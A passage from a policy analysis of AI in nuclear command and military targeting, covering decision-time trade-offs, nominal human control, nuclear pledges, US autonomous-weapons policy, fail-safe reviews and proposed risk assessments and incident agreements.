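For a counterstrike, a simple rule shows when another minute's wait is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *h* the chance that one more minute exposes a false alarm, *F* the cost of answering a false alarm and *D* the cost of a minute's delay in a real attack. Waiting is better if

(1 − *p*)*hF* > *pD*.

Suppose *p* is 50%, *h* is 20%, and a real attack would destroy a tenth of A's remaining launchers every minute. A should wait another minute if an unnecessary war would be worse for it than losing half its launchers, which it almost certainly would be. After ten minutes without anyone finding an error, *p* has risen to about 90%, and waiting another minute is worthwhile only if such a war would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as losing all the launchers A started with. The case for waiting weakens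 as checks continue to find no error, so a rule that imposes a pause should also limit its length.

### A human decision in name only

A person may formally have time to decide and still only approve what a machine has prepared. Amoroso and colleagues call this a "procedural façade of control" and attribute it to two kinds of time pressure.

In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time limits how long the president has to decide, and checking the software's output can use up the time the software saves. In an earlier illustration, software saved six minutes of staff work. The president would gain two minutes if checking the output took four, but lose one if it took seven. This calculation somewhat overstates the time lost, because staff already check the output of today's systems and can do some of the new checking while the software prepares options. Only the extra checking that delays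 the decision should be subtracted from the time saved, and nobody has published measurements of it.

In other operations, commanders create the pressure themselves. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports in the magazines +972 and Local Call about software that the Israeli military used to select targets in Gaza. According to unnamed military sources, one system raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Sources also said that another system was wrong in about 10% of cases, yet officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a person it had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied that its analysts simply follow the software.

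If a proper check takes an hour, checking 100 proposals a day takes 100 hours of work, or thirteen people on eight-hour shifts. Three people on the same shifts would have about fourteen minutes for each proposal. A commander who wants every proposal properly checked therefore has to add people or limit how many proposals the software makes, and a limit gives up some of the speed that justified buying the software.

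Fear of blame can also push officers to approve the software's proposals. An officer who wrongly overrules the software will probably be blamed personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. Commanders could require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals. They could also include proposals they know to be wrong in training exercises and count how many the officers catch. If officers miss most of them, their approval adds little protection in a real operation.

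More time does not guarantee a good check. Agahi warns about AI-generated assessments based on intelligence that nobody has adequately verified, and cites the 28 February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The software's role in that strike is unclear, and people who act on bad intelligence can make the same mistake without AI.

### What the nuclear pledges cover

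France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise of human control in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement at a meeting in Peru. Congress added a third statement in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* quotes.

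| Text | Date | Legal force | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American working paper, paragraph 5(vii) | 29 July 2022 | Political promise, not a treaty | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Biden and Xi's statement | 16 November 2024 | Political promise, not a treaty | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US act | 23 December 2024 | Statement of policy in a federal law | The execution of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons |

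The word "informing" matters most for AI because it extends the 2022 promise to warning and advice. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision itself, and Section 1638 covers carrying it out. But the three governments did not define "control and involvement". A duty officer who glances at a program's assessment and passes it on is involved, so the promise probably allows AI to detect missiles, judge whether an attack is real and rank the president's options.

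The American law states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions", which would rule out a program that launches missiles by itself. But it is a statement of policy, which normally carries no penalty, and it sets no standard for the information a president receives.

The United States already uses this freedom. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing vast streams of data. That is compatible with all three texts. The statement does not show that AI has entered launch procedures, since the command also does much ordinary intelligence and planning work.

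In paragraph 5(v) of the 2022 working paper, the three governments also say they continue to adopt procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", but they do not specify how many minutes that is. The United States keeps an option to launch under attack that might leave a president less than ten minutes to decide, and it is hard to see how that is sufficient.

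Horowitz lists only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having promised to keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear use. His list omits Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. He expects states with less secure forces to resist a common rule, because an automatic trigger may seem worth its risks to leaders who fear that a fast attack could kill them. Such a rule would prohibit a fully automatic dead hand but might allow a Perimeter-type system with a duty crew.

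A Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has gone further and proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command, according to Horowitz. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. They could confirm that a launch console needs a person to turn a key, but not whether that person relies on a program's advice, and a government could change the software after the inspection. Promises to keep humans in control therefore depend largely on leaders wanting to make the decision themselves. Most probably do, so such promises are easy to keep but change little.

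### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt. The directive binds the department, but the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

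The current directive also excludes cyber weapons, and because it applies to weapon systems, a program that only warns or recommends can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A bill in the U.S. Congress might have a similar effect, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human help, while the current directive requires a weapon to both select and engage them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that an update would be enough. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition.

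President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security. Its public text promises a classified annex and does not mention nuclear weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

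That reading is mostly fair, but Trump also ordered standard methods for testing AI and required systems to be reliable and controllable. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An automated weapon meets that definition if a person can watch it and stop it, even with only two seconds to act.

According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April to describe future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and to add that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the two statements can both be true, but the doctrine offers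 little assurance that this practice will last.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence authorisation act includes a similar command, but it is not law. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set further deadlines on about 30 November. The command would give autonomous weapons a four-star advocate, while no comparable office exists to argue for slower decisions, though creating it would not itself shorten anyone's decision time.

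### Fail-safe reviews

In periodic nuclear fail-safe reviews, independent experts look for ways in which accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised people could cause a nuclear launch. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, led an American review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. Reviewers can ask simple questions that the systems' daily users no longer ask, such as why a test message has the same format as an attack warning.

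The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that cover AI. It doubts some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also wants reviewers to look beyond nuclear command to intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, where AI may influence what leaders believe about an attack.

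The two American reviews were about thirty years apart, but the Department of War wants to use new commercial models within thirty days of their release. Because a review that approves one version provides little evidence about the next, governments would need a small permanent team to re-examine a system after each important change, as well as occasional large studies.

Few officials oppose safety reviews in principle. They are more likely to resist giving reviewers access, because a useful review exposes secret weaknesses to outsiders, and armed forces may fear embarrassment or a loss of funds. Other countries cannot check how honestly a government carried out its review. This matters less than it would for a treaty, because a government that finds and repairs a fault in its own warning system makes both itself and its rivals safer, even if the rivals do nothing.

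### Risk assessment before AI enters nuclear command

The Federation of American Scientists published a more specific plan for testing each AI system before it enters US nuclear command. Nuclear policy officials, Strategic Command, the nuclear weapons agency and the research agency DARPA would write the standard together. It would cover three dangers:

- false statements that a model presents with confidence;
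- excessive trust by the people who use it;
- attacks on its data, code or inputs.

The second test is the most useful because it covers the crew and the software together. A program that scores well by itself could fail if its confident wording persuades tired officers to accept false warnings. Evaluators would run the test under conditions close to real duty, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. If the standard required crews to reject at least 90% of false warnings, evaluators would need to see them reject 29 independent false warnings in a row to be 95% confident that they met it.

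Under the plan, Strategic Command and CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, would apply the standard. Both have the necessary knowledge, but CDAO also promotes the spread of AI, so it would have a conflict of interest. The plan would also give DARPA and CDAO a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal. An independent evaluator with the power to delay a system would be a better safeguard.

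This proposal conflicts with Hegseth's AI strategy, under which a board can waive testing rules that are not set by law. His fear of falling behind rivals matters less for nuclear warning than for most military software, because a country with submarines at sea loses little by adopting a new program a year later. Congress could protect the assessment by writing it into law and having its auditors check the results, though foreign governments would have to accept those results without verifying them.

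### Giving up reliance on launch on warning

A president could order planners to assume that American ICBMs will not launch before enemy warheads arrive. This would protect decision time more than any change to software, giving the president hours or days instead of minutes. It would also remove one of the main reasons for using AI to speed up nuclear warning. However, an attack might destroy many of the ICBMs, so the United States would rely more on its submarines and on communications that survive the attack.

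Opponents can repeat Harold Brown's argument that the possibility of an early launch deters an attack on the silos. Many in Congress also want to protect the ICBM force. For years, annual defence acts have prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 of the missiles, and earlier versions also barred spending to lower their alert level. The act for fiscal year 2026 made the minimum of 400 permanent law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The minimum commits the country to keeping its most exposed weapons, and planners will want a use for them, though it does not oblige a president to fire them early.

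Russia could not confirm that the plans had changed, because the missiles would look the same from space. Removing warheads or blocking silo doors would be easier to inspect, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Such steps could also create a race to restore the missiles in a crisis. Even without inspections, changing the plans would reduce the danger that an American president starts a war over a false alarm. Russian leaders would benefit from that even if they doubted the announcement, but they would be less likely to launch early themselves only if they believed it.

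### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies agreed on signals, notifications and rules for ships operating close together, and he thinks this reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". A modern version would encourage governments to share information about autonomous systems in the field and to tell each other when one malfunctions.

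In the border incident, B shot down the drone after twenty seconds, so a telephone call would have come too late. The drone would have needed an automatic distress signal that B's software could recognise. An attacker could send the same signal from a drone on a real mission, so B should still be free to shoot down anything that threatens it. A and B would respond to the signal by holding back the rockets that would otherwise follow.

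Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. American officials may resist sharing details that could help China make its own AI more reliable, and other armed forces have the same worry. He therefore thinks measures that improve safety without improving performance are the easiest, but admits nobody yet knows how to do this technically.

Compliance with limits on autonomy is difficult to check because an outsider cannot see whether a person approves a weapon's shots. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it regulated movements, which a neighbour's radar can measure, instead of software. For example, both sides could keep armed drones at least ten kilometres from the border. A drone that drifted off course at 100 kilometres an hour would then take at least six minutes to reach the border, which would give the two headquarters time to talk.
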